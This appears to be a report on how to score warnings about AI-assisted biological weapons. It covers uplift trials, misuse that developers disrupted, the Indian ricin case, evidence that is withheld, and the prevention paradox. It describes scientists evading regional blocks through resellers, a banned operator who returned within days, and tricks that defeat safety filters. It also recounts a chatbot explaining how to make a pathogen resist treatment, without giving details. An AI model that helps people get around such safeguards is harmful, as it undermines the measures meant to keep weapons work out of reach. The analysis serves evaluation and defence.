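### Beginners at a computer

Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave beginners questions from eight biology benchmarks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

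A sceptical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts accuracy at 5% without AI and 17% with it. Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably includes some statistical adjustment. AI did improve the beginners' accuracy, but they were still wrong about five times in six. Whether that matters depends on the task. An attacker who can easily check each answer may get by with many wrong ones, but a wrong answer in a laboratory can waste a week.

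This is good evidence that AI helps beginners find biological knowledge. But the result would be about as likely whether or not AI could also help them complete the practical work, so answering that question took a laboratory experiment.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had tried to predict the results of this trial.

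The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates from the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A computer program assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use.

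The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from. The main outcome, which Active Site had registered beforehand, was the share of people who completed all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
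| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

#### What the result excludes

The null result doesn't show that AI was useless. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

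The likelihood ratio gives a better idea of what they learned. The table compares "AI has no effect" with three larger effects, allowing each the underlying success rate that fits the data best:

| Suppose AI multiplies the success rate by | The trial favours "no effect" by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 7 to 1 |
| 5 | 39 to 1 |

A scorer can use these figures to mark the invented warning from the start of this report, which claimed that chatbots "can now coach a beginner through difficult laboratory work". If somebody had published it in summer 2025 and meant that three times as many beginners would succeed, the trial would count against it by 7 to 1. If they meant a 30% improvement, the trial would hardly count against it. Eight weeks of laboratory work therefore produced more evidence about the coaching claim than 91 years without an attack would produce about whether the annual risk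 is 0.3% or 1.5%, although the coaching claim is narrower.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in one statistical model to look for smaller effects. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On that estimate, a modest benefit is more likely than no benefit, and a very large benefit is unlikely.

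The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because someone who gives up at the first step of a task also counts as failing all the later ones. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of the other group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but it was one of several comparisons, and the test was one-sided, meaning it could detect only an advantage from AI, which makes significance easier to reach.

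I would...

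## Should foiled plots and blocked misuse count?

Laboratory trials cannot show whether anyone wants to carry out an attack, so a scorer has to look at people who tried, or seemed to be trying, but did not complete one. These near misses are more common than disasters, so they supply data sooner. With enough of them, a scorer could use the measures Peirce and Gilbert developed for tornado forecasts.

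But a simple count gives a plot with a one-in-ten chance of killing thousands the same weight as a plot with a one-in-a-million chance. Nuclear regulators have worked on this problem since the 1970s.

### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979. A *precursor* is an event at a power plant that could have severely damaged the reactor core if more had gone wrong. Staff read the reports that plants file, pick out the worrying events and calculate the chance that each would have ended in core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million.

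To get that number, as the NRC (1999) explained, staff map the failures that occurred onto the accident sequences in a risk model. Suppose, in a much simplified example, that a core melts only if the plant loses outside power, its backup generators fail (1 in 100) and its last emergency pump fails too (1 in 50). A storm cuts the power, and everything else works. The event scores

1/100 × 1/50 = 1/5,000

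The staff give no credit for the generators having started, because they might have failed. If they had failed and only the pump had worked, the score would be 1/50. When the staff find broken equipment but no storm or other trigger occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while the equipment was out of service.

Most reports don't get that far. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 event reports for 2024, of which staff screened out 141 at the first stage. For the years 1969 to 2005, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives a total of 63,005 events and conditions, of which 262 passed the threshold:

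| Chance of core damage | Number of events |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 25 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 71 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 140 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 21 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 2 |
| Above 1 in 10 | 3 |

One of the three events in the bottom row is Three Mile Island, where a core partly melted in 1979. The probabilities of the other 261 add up to between 0.26 and 2.6 accidents, depending on where each event falls within its band, which is consistent with one actual meltdown. This is a loose check, but no one can do even that for biological plots.

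Plots are hard to score because we lack the data for a risk model. Engineers know roughly how often generators fail to start, because plants test them repeatedly. Nobody has a comparable record of how often people who set up a home laboratory make something that works, or how often those people then manage to use it.

Ricin, a plant toxin, has one of the longer records. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. The reasoning behind the rule of three then gives a 95% upper bound of about 7% on the chance that such a plot causes mass casualties, but no lower bound. The true figure could be 7% or one in a million, so any precise score for a single plot would mostly reflect the scorer's prior opinion.

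### Three questions to fix in advance

Since the NRC's arithmetic isn't available, a scorer can instead sort cases by asking a few questions about each one, provided that the questions and the acceptable evidence are fixed before the cases come in.

- **Was there intent to harm?** A conviction or an undisputed confession would settle this. An arrest wouldn't.
- **Did AI help beyond what a search engine would have provided?** A researcher at Moonshot, a company that works against online extremism, puts the test in similar terms in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*: would the person have been unable to get the information otherwise? Using a chatbot is not enough.
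- **What stopped it?** If the plotters couldn't do the practical work, the case supports sceptics who think skill is the main obstacle. If they had a working weapon and the police got lucky, it supports the people giving warnings.

"Unknown" has to be a permitted answer to all three. Otherwise scorers will fill the gaps with whatever they already believe.

### Anthropic's five cases

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases concern biology. All five involve working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and most of the scientists have some link to a state institution or programme.

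In the first case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the research, which would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. In the second, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The third was a grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system. The last two concerned venoms and toxins, and their aims were largely medical.

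Anthropic wrote of these scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". So the answer to the first question is "unknown" for all five. Anthropic argues that one should expect this uncertainty with a sophisticated weapons programme, because its scientists would hide their purpose or might not know it themselves. Thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and most believed their research was basic or defensive.

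The historical point is fair, but it weakens the cases as evidence. If weapons research looks just like medical research, research that looks medical is about as likely to turn up with or without a weapons programme behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic has a 90% chance of finding five cases like these if some state is using Claude for weapons work and a 75% chance if none is. The cases would then favour the possibility that a state is doing so by only 1.2 to 1.

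The scientists' secrecy doesn't add much evidence either. They hid their locations, but an ordinary virologist in a blocked country would have to do the same to use Claude. The instruction in the fifth case to keep the identity of certain agents vague in progress reports is more suspicious, but scientists also hide details from rivals.

The answer to the second question varies by case. Anthropic judged the help in the bird flu case limited and mostly clerical, because its filters had confined the scientist to its weakest models. It made no such estimate for the other four cases. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. That is plainly more than a search engine does, although a grant application is still far from an experiment, and further from a weapon.

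The third question also has an awkward answer. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator in the first case returned within days, and the virus research continued. The filter hardly interfered with the venom and toxin work, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic says it banned the accounts in those two cases for breaking its regional rules.

The cases therefore don't support warnings about novices. They are fairly good evidence that AI speeds up experts' work, and the third case is the clearest example. On warnings about states, they are strong evidence that scientists in state-backed programmes want American models enough to evade the restrictions on them, but very weak evidence that states are using those models to build weapons.

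### The ricin case in India

The alleged plot in India offers much better evidence of intent than the previous example, but much worse evidence about AI. In November 2025, police in Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor from Hyderabad and two younger men. Police allege that the three planned a mass poisoning with ricin, directed by a handler in the Islamic State's Khorasan branch.

Officials told The Indian Express, in *From invisible life to national probe*, that the doctor's AI searches and the items seized from his home indicated that he was trying to make the toxin. His lawyer says that a stranger lured him into the castor oil business with promises of money and never told him to extract ricin. India's National Investigation Agency has since charged all three men. International Business Times UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* says the charges have not been tested in court. The newspaper Gujarat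 Samachar reported that a judge refused the doctor bail in August 2026 and said that the home laboratory and the illegal pistol made his intentions clear. Because this was a bail ruling, not a verdict, a scorer should record the intent as alleged and revisit that entry after the trial.

The chatbot's contribution is unclear. Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) names ChatGPT, but it also lists search engines and detailed instructions from the handler. Indago's software drafted that assessment from press reports, and nobody edited it. Alexe cites Indago when she calls the case an early example of AI-assisted research in a toxin plot. The investigation agency's statement, as reported in Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*, describes foreign handlers and a secret laboratory but doesn't mention a chatbot. A reader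 of all these accounts might think several sources had confirmed AI's role, when they may all come from the same police claims.

A confidential tip led police to the doctor's car. But investigators believe he had neither isolated the toxin nor found a way to deliver it, so he might have failed even if they had missed him.

If the allegations are true, the case gives weak support to warnings about novices, though a general physician is neither a complete beginner nor a weapons specialist. It shows that somebody with violent aims consulted a chatbot about a toxin, but not that the answers helped him. Ricin plots or incidents occur nearly once a year, so another in 2025 would be unsurprising without AI. Ricin poisoning also doesn't spread from person to person, so the case provides almost no evidence about the chance of an AI-enabled pandemic.

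### Why a rising count may mean nothing

Suppose 20 people a year misuse a chatbot for biology, and the developer catches 10% of them. It reports two cases. If it hires more investigators and catches 40%, it reports eight, so the number of reported cases quadruples even though the amount of misuse hasn't changed.

The nuclear figures probably contain a similar distortion. Mild events should be the most common, yet the table has 25 events in its mildest band and 140 in a band a hundred times more severe. The earlier reviews most likely missed many of the mild events, even though nuclear plants have to report what goes wrong.

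AI developers mostly choose what to publish about misuse. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable it found, not typical ones, and that to its knowledge no other private company had published evidence of this kind. So the lack of cases from other developers doesn't mean nobody misuses their models. Misuse also goes uncounted when people run a model on their own computer or when the police never learn of a plot.

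Some counts are deliberately limited to certain regions. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), covers twelve violent plots in which people used chatbots, but only in Europe and North America. It would exclude the Indian case however strong the evidence became.

Labels can inflate a count as well. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents includes an entry on a bombing in India, *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026). Its explanation, which is marked as AI-generated, calls AI's role "pivotal" because the accused had reportedly used ChatGPT and other systems for research. News coverage also introduces mistakes. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that the five cases "provide evidence of capability", but Anthropic had written that about laboratory evaluations.

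The most useful number in Anthropic's report, which got little attention, comes from a search of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. The search found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because it covered a fixed period and a defined group of users, Anthropic could repeat it every few months with the same rules. If misuse hadn't changed, a second search would have about a one in 40 chance of finding 54 or more efforts, so a result that high would be worth investigating. Anthropic says only that "some" of the 35 had serious potential for misuse, and an exact count would also help.

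### Ambiguous research

Sceptics can reasonably object that counting cases like Anthropic's inflates the tally. A laboratory that studied bird flu to prepare a vaccine would count as a near miss because one of its staff used a reseller to reach Claude. Thirty-five such laboratories would add 35 near misses to the count, and a minister might conclude that an attack was close when nobody had planned one.

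The argument for counting these cases is that they are almost the only field data available. Anthropic's records show what scientists ask for when they choose their own tasks, and what the filters let through, whereas volunteers in a trial do the tasks that researchers give them. No exam would have revealed that a reseller's customer could get a complete grant application on a sensitive virus in an hour.

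Both sides are right about different uses of the data, so it makes sense to keep two lists. Cases with established intent go on a list of near misses. Ambiguous research goes on a list of uses of concern, which can inform safeguards but never counts toward the number of plots. Anthropic's five cases would all go on the second list. The Indian case would go on the first if the court convicts, with AI's contribution recorded as "unknown".

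Forecasters could then register predictions about the first list, for example:

> By 31 December 2031, will at least three separate court cases have led to convictions for preparing, in 2027 or 2028, an attack with a biological agent or toxin? If so, will the courts in at least two of those cases have found that an AI system gave the plotters useful help that they had failed to find elsewhere?

A sceptic who thinks chatbots add little could give the first question a high probability and the second a very low one. Someone who expects AI to turn many more people into capable attackers should give the second a much higher probability, and by 2032 one of the two forecasters would have a clearly better score.

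## How should a warning be judged when its evidence is withheld?

When a court convicts a plotter, it usually explains why, so anyone can check whether the case belongs on a list of near misses. Much of the other evidence about AI and biological weapons stays private. For example, an expert says that a chatbot frightened him but can't say which one, or a company describes misuse without naming the country. Such claims may be true and important, but they should persuade readers less than they would if the evidence were public. How much less depends mainly on who makes the claim and why they are withholding the evidence.

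### Reasons for secrecy

David Relman is a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats. In the summer of 2025, an AI company hired him to test a chatbot before its release. By his account in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the chatbot explained one evening how to make a well-known pathogen resist treatment and how to release it without being caught. He was so shaken that he went for a walk. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient.

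Relman asked the newspaper not to print the pathogen's name and other details because they might inspire an attack. He didn't name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. The company could release him from that agreement at any time, but publishing the details of an attack would still be dangerous.

Evidence may also be classified or commercially confidential. Sometimes the public can't tell which reason applies. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists an appendix whose title is redacted.

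The reason for withholding evidence matters because it determines who could still review it. Danger may justify keeping a laboratory protocol out of a newspaper, but it is a poor reason to withhold it from a virologist with a security clearance. A trade secret can be shown to a reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement. If an organisation says its evidence is too dangerous to publish and then refuses to show it to a vetted expert, danger can't be the whole explanation, and the evidence is more likely to be weak.

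Secrecy also limits what the people giving warnings know. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it wrote, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that "we have a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because of restrictions on access to information. Anthropic can test its own models, but it has to rely much more on guesswork about what attackers want and can already do, so readers should discount its unseen evidence about attackers more heavily than its unseen evidence about Claude.

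### How far an unseen claim should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could really help an attacker. An organisation then announces that it has alarming evidence but can't show it. If the organisation was 90% likely to announce this whether or not the model was dangerous, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the reader's estimate should stay at 20%.

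Now suppose that the organisation also publishes null results. It would still raise the alarm 90% of the time if the model was dangerous, but only 20% of the time if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, so an alarm should raise the reader's probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 53%. If the organisation publishes a null result 10% of the time for a dangerous model and 80% of the time for a harmless one, a null result should lower that probability from 20% to 3%.

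The same reasoning gives a discount for unseen evidence. Let h be the chance that the organisation's announcement depends on what it found, so that 1 − h is the chance that it would have raised the alarm regardless. Let a be the probability of finding this evidence if the model is dangerous, and b the probability if it isn't. Someone who sees the evidence gets a likelihood ratio of a/b. Someone who only hears about it gets

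(ha + 1 − h) / (hb + 1 − h)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.04, the evidence would favour danger by 20 to 1 if the reader could see it. The table shows what is left of that when they can't:

| Chance that the announcement depends on the evidence (h) | Likelihood ratio | A reader at 20% moves to |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 83% |
| 90% | 6.0 | 60% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 30% |
| 0% | 1 | 20% |

Even a 10% suspicion that the organisation would have raised the alarm anyway removes most of the evidence's force. If h is the probability that it would not have done so, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/(1 − h), which is 10 to 1 when h is 90%. A better reason to trust the organisation raises that limit by increasing h, while a more frightening description of the hidden evidence does not.

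The best guide to h is what else an organisation publishes. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) compared early studies of whether chatbots help people plan attacks. RAND and OpenAI had published their null results and said how many people took part. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving the number of participants or making clear whether the difference was statistically significant. On that record, a reader in 2024 had more reason to trust a claim with withheld evidence if it came from RAND than if it came from Anthropic.

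Anthropic has since published conclusions that don't fit an organisation that always raises the alarm. Its *Risk Report* rated the risk of its models helping someone produce known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". But a company has commercial reasons to call its own products safe, so its reassurances should be given less weight too. Embarrassing admissions are better evidence of candour, because a company seems to have little reason to make them up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its biological weapons filters had not run on traffic from the platforms where outside contractors rate its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access.

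Some reassuring statements from governments, such as the MI5 head's remark that AI has not yet affected biological weapons, presumably also rest on withheld evidence. The head of a security service usually has more to gain from playing a threat up than from playing it down, so his remark carries more weight than the same remark from an AI company would.

### Ways to back up a hidden claim

#### Publish a hash now and the text later

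A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 of them. If someone changes one comma in the file, the string comes out completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to find a different file with the same hash. An author can use this to commit to a claim without revealing it:

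1. Write down the claim and the evidence, and add a long random number.
2. Compute the hash of the whole file and publish it somewhere that records the date.
3. Later, publish the file. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check that it matches.

The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only the name of a pathogen, an outsider could hash every name on a list of pathogens until one matched.

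A matching hash proves that the file existed by the time the hash was published and hasn't changed since, but not that its contents are true. If Relman had published a hash of his transcript in 2025 and the transcript itself in 2030, we would know that he hadn't embellished it between those dates, but not that a chatbot had written it. The company's own logs could show whether one had.

A hash also doesn't stop people from revealing only their successes. A forecaster could hash two files with contradictory predictions and later open only the correct one. Forecasters should therefore keep a public, numbered list of their hashes and commit to opening all of the files. Some files may never be safe to open in full, but hashing the methods, the results and the dangerous details separately lets the forecaster reveal the harmless parts.

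#### Let independent experts see it

METR (2026) reviewed a section on AI automating research in Anthropic's *Risk Report*. The review shows what outsiders can do with access to non-public material, though its subject wasn't biology. METR thought the section's evidence was inadequate to establish Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

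Someone who asked only whether the reviewer agreed with Anthropic would have missed the criticism. The review also seems to have had some effect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which takes into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, raises no remaining complaint about how the company presented its evidence.

Reviewers can judge only what the organisation gives them, and they may disagree about what it means. The New York Times obtained more than a dozen chatbot conversations from scientists and showed the transcripts to seven experts. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Google's biologists reviewed one scientist's conversations with its Gemini model and concluded that the information was already public and not harmful. Reviewers can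 confirm that a transcript exists and matches its description, but finding out whether it would help an attacker requires a trial.

The newspaper doesn't say whether Relman's conversation was among those the seven experts read. His story opens the article, yet readers have less chance of checking it than some of the others, which name the chatbot and so let readers put similar questions to it. Even that check works only for a while. Google, for example, told the newspaper that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions.

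Anyone who publishes a review should state what the reviewers saw, who chose them and whether any objected. If a company consults ten experts but quotes only the two most enthusiastic, neither the company nor its readers learn much from the experts.

#### Report the method without the recipe

Most of the information a reader needs to judge a test isn't dangerous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting how AI models perform on chemical and biological question sets. Under these criteria, developers should state, among other things, how many questions there were, how they graded the answers, which safeguards were active, how human experts did, and what result would have changed their conclusion.

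STREAM asks for at least one example question from each test, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. A sample entry by McCaslin and colleagues hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but a reader can still see what kind of task it is and roughly how much detail a good answer contains. If a developer considers some detail too sensitive, it can share that detail with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement without losing marks.

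In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, although they invited the companies to dispute their findings. They found seven criteria that none of the reports met. For instance, no report included an example question or concrete conditions under which its conclusions would be false.

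Such details can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that its o3 model got 59% on an easier version of the virology troubleshooting test, in which the model picks one correct answer. The older o1 got the same score, which suggests no progress. But when SecureBio tested both models in the format it recommends, where the model has to pick every correct answer, o3 got 44% and o1 got 35%.

STREAM grades how a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test could get full marks if it were described honestly. Readers would still have to trust that the developer ran the test as described. The standard also doesn't cover uplift trials or the kind of open-ended probing that Relman did.

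#### Publish scores but keep the questions private

Developers have two reasons to withhold test questions: publishing them could be dangerous, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then do well from memory. Readers can still compare models from the scores alone, provided that the questions and the marking stay the same.

The scores give readers little information about what the test measures, though. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that a reader can't tell whether the questions tested recall of simple facts or reasoning and planning, which have very different implications for risk. The set is also so small that a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, and a rise to 70% in the next model could easily be chance.

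Private questions work better when an outside body owns them and gives the same test to every company's models. A developer then can't choose an easier format, and the outside body can vouch for the results without publishing the questions.

#### Set a date for release

Researchers who find a flaw in a computer program often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. A deadline like this keeps evidence from being withheld indefinitely and gives a scorer a date to look again.

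The right date for releasing withheld evidence depends on why it was withheld. A company could let a tester speak once it has withdrawn the model he tested. Biological details are harder, because the same instructions may be just as dangerous in ten years, even if the developer has fixed the chatbot. For those, the author can set a date for releasing an outline and leave the rest to reviewers. Readers can't check the evidence until the promised date arrives, and the organisation can break the promise. Breaking it would be more awkward if an outside body held a copy and published it on that date unless it received written reasons for a delay.

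### Can anyone check Anthropic's cases?

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse described five cases of sensitive biological research. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an unnamed user of the social network X who responded that "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that news media repeat it uncritically. The complaint deserves an answer, even though it came from one person.

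Outsiders can check almost nothing about the biology cases in Anthropic's report. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, along with details of the agents and techniques. It explained that identifying the scientists could put them in danger, which is a good reason. Other investigators can check some claims elsewhere in the report, because Anthropic published web domains and a network address used by a dating scam, and noted that Microsoft had already described the methods of one group of hackers.

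Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that two outside experts read the report before its release. Andrew Weber was the US assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, and Susan Monarez is a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Both took the findings very seriously, and Weber called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models.

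Weber's claims went further than Anthropic's, though an outside reader would ideally restrain a company's claims. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Volz reports that Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, which is different from reviewing the chats behind it. Their reaction is good evidence that people who know the field find the account plausible and serious. It doesn't show that the account is accurate, or that Anthropic included everything that would make the research look more innocent.

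The discount should therefore differ from claim to claim. Anthropic probably didn't invent the basic story that scientists in blocked countries used Claude for work on dangerous viruses. It says it shared findings from the first case with government authorities and other AI companies, who could contradict it. It also admitted that the operator it banned in that case was back within days. A reader might reasonably put h at 95%, which would allow a likelihood ratio of up to 20 to 1. Weber's claim that the users were weapons developers deserves much less weight unless he has evidence that Anthropic lacks.

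Anthropic's choice of which cases to publish is a bigger worry than the possibility that it invented them, because it concludes from those cases that the most capable biology models should be available only to vetted users. Anthropic could answer much of the complaint about withheld evidence by giving reviewers the kind of access METR had and asking them to report publicly whether the chats match the descriptions, whether Anthropic omitted anything that points to a harmless purpose, and how many other cases it considered. Reviewers could do this without naming any laboratory.

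### Recording the claim as unscored

If neither the public nor an independent reviewer can check a claim, a scorer should record it as *unscored* and set a date for review. Marking it wrong would punish people who have good reasons to withhold their evidence, while marking it right would reward them for making claims that nobody can contradict.

This applies only to claims about the hidden evidence itself. If an organisation says secret tests have convinced it that a trial will show a large uplift for beginners by the end of 2028, the scorer can apply the Brier rule to that forecast even if the tests never become public. Someone with good secret evidence should do better on such forecasts than people without it, so comparing their scores may be the best check available to outsiders.

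For the two cases here, the entries might look like this:

| Claim | Why the evidence is private | Who could confirm it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gave Relman a plan for an attack | A confidentiality agreement, and danger | The company that hired him | April 2027 |
| Scientists in blocked countries used Claude for sensitive virus research | It could expose the scientists to harm | Reviewers with access to the chats | September 2027 |

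On the review date, the scorer checks whether anyone has released the evidence or an independent expert has examined it. If so, the claim gets a score; otherwise the scorer sets a new review date and adds the claim to a public count of that organisation's overdue claims. An overdue claim may still be true, but a dozen of them give readers a reason to use a lower h the next time the organisation makes a claim whose evidence it can't show.

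## Who gets credit when a warning changes what developers do?

When a warning leads developers or governments to prevent an attack, the attack that would have proved the warning right never happens. Unlike withheld evidence, which an organisation can release later, that proof will never exist. The people who gave the warning may then look like alarmists. Others whose warnings were wrong may claim credit for preventing attacks that were never going to happen.

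### The prevention paradox

In arguments about disasters, people use the term *prevention paradox* to mean that successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. In *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterwards. One of his critics had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never came. Tabarrok replied that one reason was the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone.

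Ozone is an unusually easy case because scientists can measure ozone-depleting chemicals in the air and the state of the ozone layer itself, so they don't have to infer success from cancers that people didn't get. Nobody has a comparable direct measurement for biological attacks.

Epidemiologists use the phrase "prevention paradox" for something else. Geoffrey Rose applied it to a preventive measure that greatly benefits a population but, as *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* quotes him, "offers little to each participating individual". If a million people change their diet and 1,000 of them avoid a heart attack as a result, the other 999,000 changed theirs without getting that benefit. Screening DNA orders is similar, since nearly all the customers who fill in the forms were never going to hurt anyone. But Rose's paradox is about who benefits, and it would exist even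 if everyone knew exactly how many heart attacks the diet had prevented.

### The Year 2000 problem

The best-known argument of this kind is about the Y2K bug. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many systems would read the year 2000 as 1900. Engineers feared that banks would miscalculate interest and power grids might fail. Scientific American's *Y2What?* puts the cost of finding and fixing the faults at more than $100 billion in the United States and more than $250 billion worldwide. Very little broke on January 1, 2000.

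Some people concluded that the programmers had exaggerated, because South Korea and Russia had reportedly done little to prepare and suffered little. The standard reply, published in The Conversation, is that suppliers sent corrected software worldwide, so countries that didn't prepare benefited from the work of those that did.

The quiet night is only weak evidence for one view over the other. Suppose there was a 90% chance of a quiet night if the fault was serious and engineers repaired it, and a 99% chance if the fault was never serious. The quiet night then favours the second view by only 1.1 to 1. Officials' claim that they prevented a disaster is no better as evidence, because after spending $100 billion they would probably have said so in either case.

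Comparing countries would be informative if some of them had neither made repairs nor received any. South Korea didn't meet that condition. According to Communications of the ACM, it had a few failures, including a heating system that malfunctioned in an apartment complex and a computer that recorded a newborn's birth date as 1900. These show that the fault was real and did little harm in those places, but an apartment's heating is a poor guide to what would have happened to a national power grid.

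A more direct test was to take a copy of the unrepaired software, set its clock forward and see what broke. The Conversation says that code reviews and preparedness exercises gave ample evidence that the trouble would have been much worse if nobody had acted, though it doesn't describe the results. The repairs probably prevented serious failures, but that doesn't show that every programmer was worth hiring or that $100 billion was the right amount to spend.

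### Four links between a warning and a safer world

Suppose a biosecurity group warns that a chatbot could help terrorists, a developer adds a filter, and no attack follows. To earn credit, the group needs evidence for four separate claims:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The developer heard the warning | Dated meetings, or citations in the developer's own documents |
| The warning changed a decision | A plan from before the warning that differs from what the developer did |
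| The measure works | Tests of the same model with and without it |
| The risk was real | Trials showing that the unprotected model helps people do dangerous work, and evidence that someone would have misused it |

Good evidence for one claim can't make up for a lack of evidence for another, because the probability that all four are true can't be higher than that of the least likely one. If the claims were independent and had probabilities of 95%, 20%, 80% and 30%, the chance that all four were true would be under 5%.

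Two decisions in 2025 make good tests, since both companies published their reasons.

#### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter ASL-3 protections, including filters that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons. It had heard the warnings; its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions advice from SecureBio, the consulting firm Deloitte and a wider group of experts who met through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

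It's harder to show that any outside warning changed the decision. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to protect its next model, Claude Opus 4, whether or not tests had shown a need. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were needed, and it expected to need practice with them. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related test tasks, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic's own policy required the stricter protections unless the company could show that a model was well below the danger threshold.

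The experts' influence is easier to see in the design. They advised that AI would mostly help with long processes that need repeated conversations. Anthropic therefore concentrated on blocking tricks that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many questions, and put less effort into hiding single facts that anyone can look up. A scorer can give the experts some credit for that choice even if Anthropic would have added filters without them.

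Some evidence suggests that the safeguards work. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it knew of no trick of this kind that had become public since it launched the filters. It had found some privately, and fixing them took longer than it had hoped.

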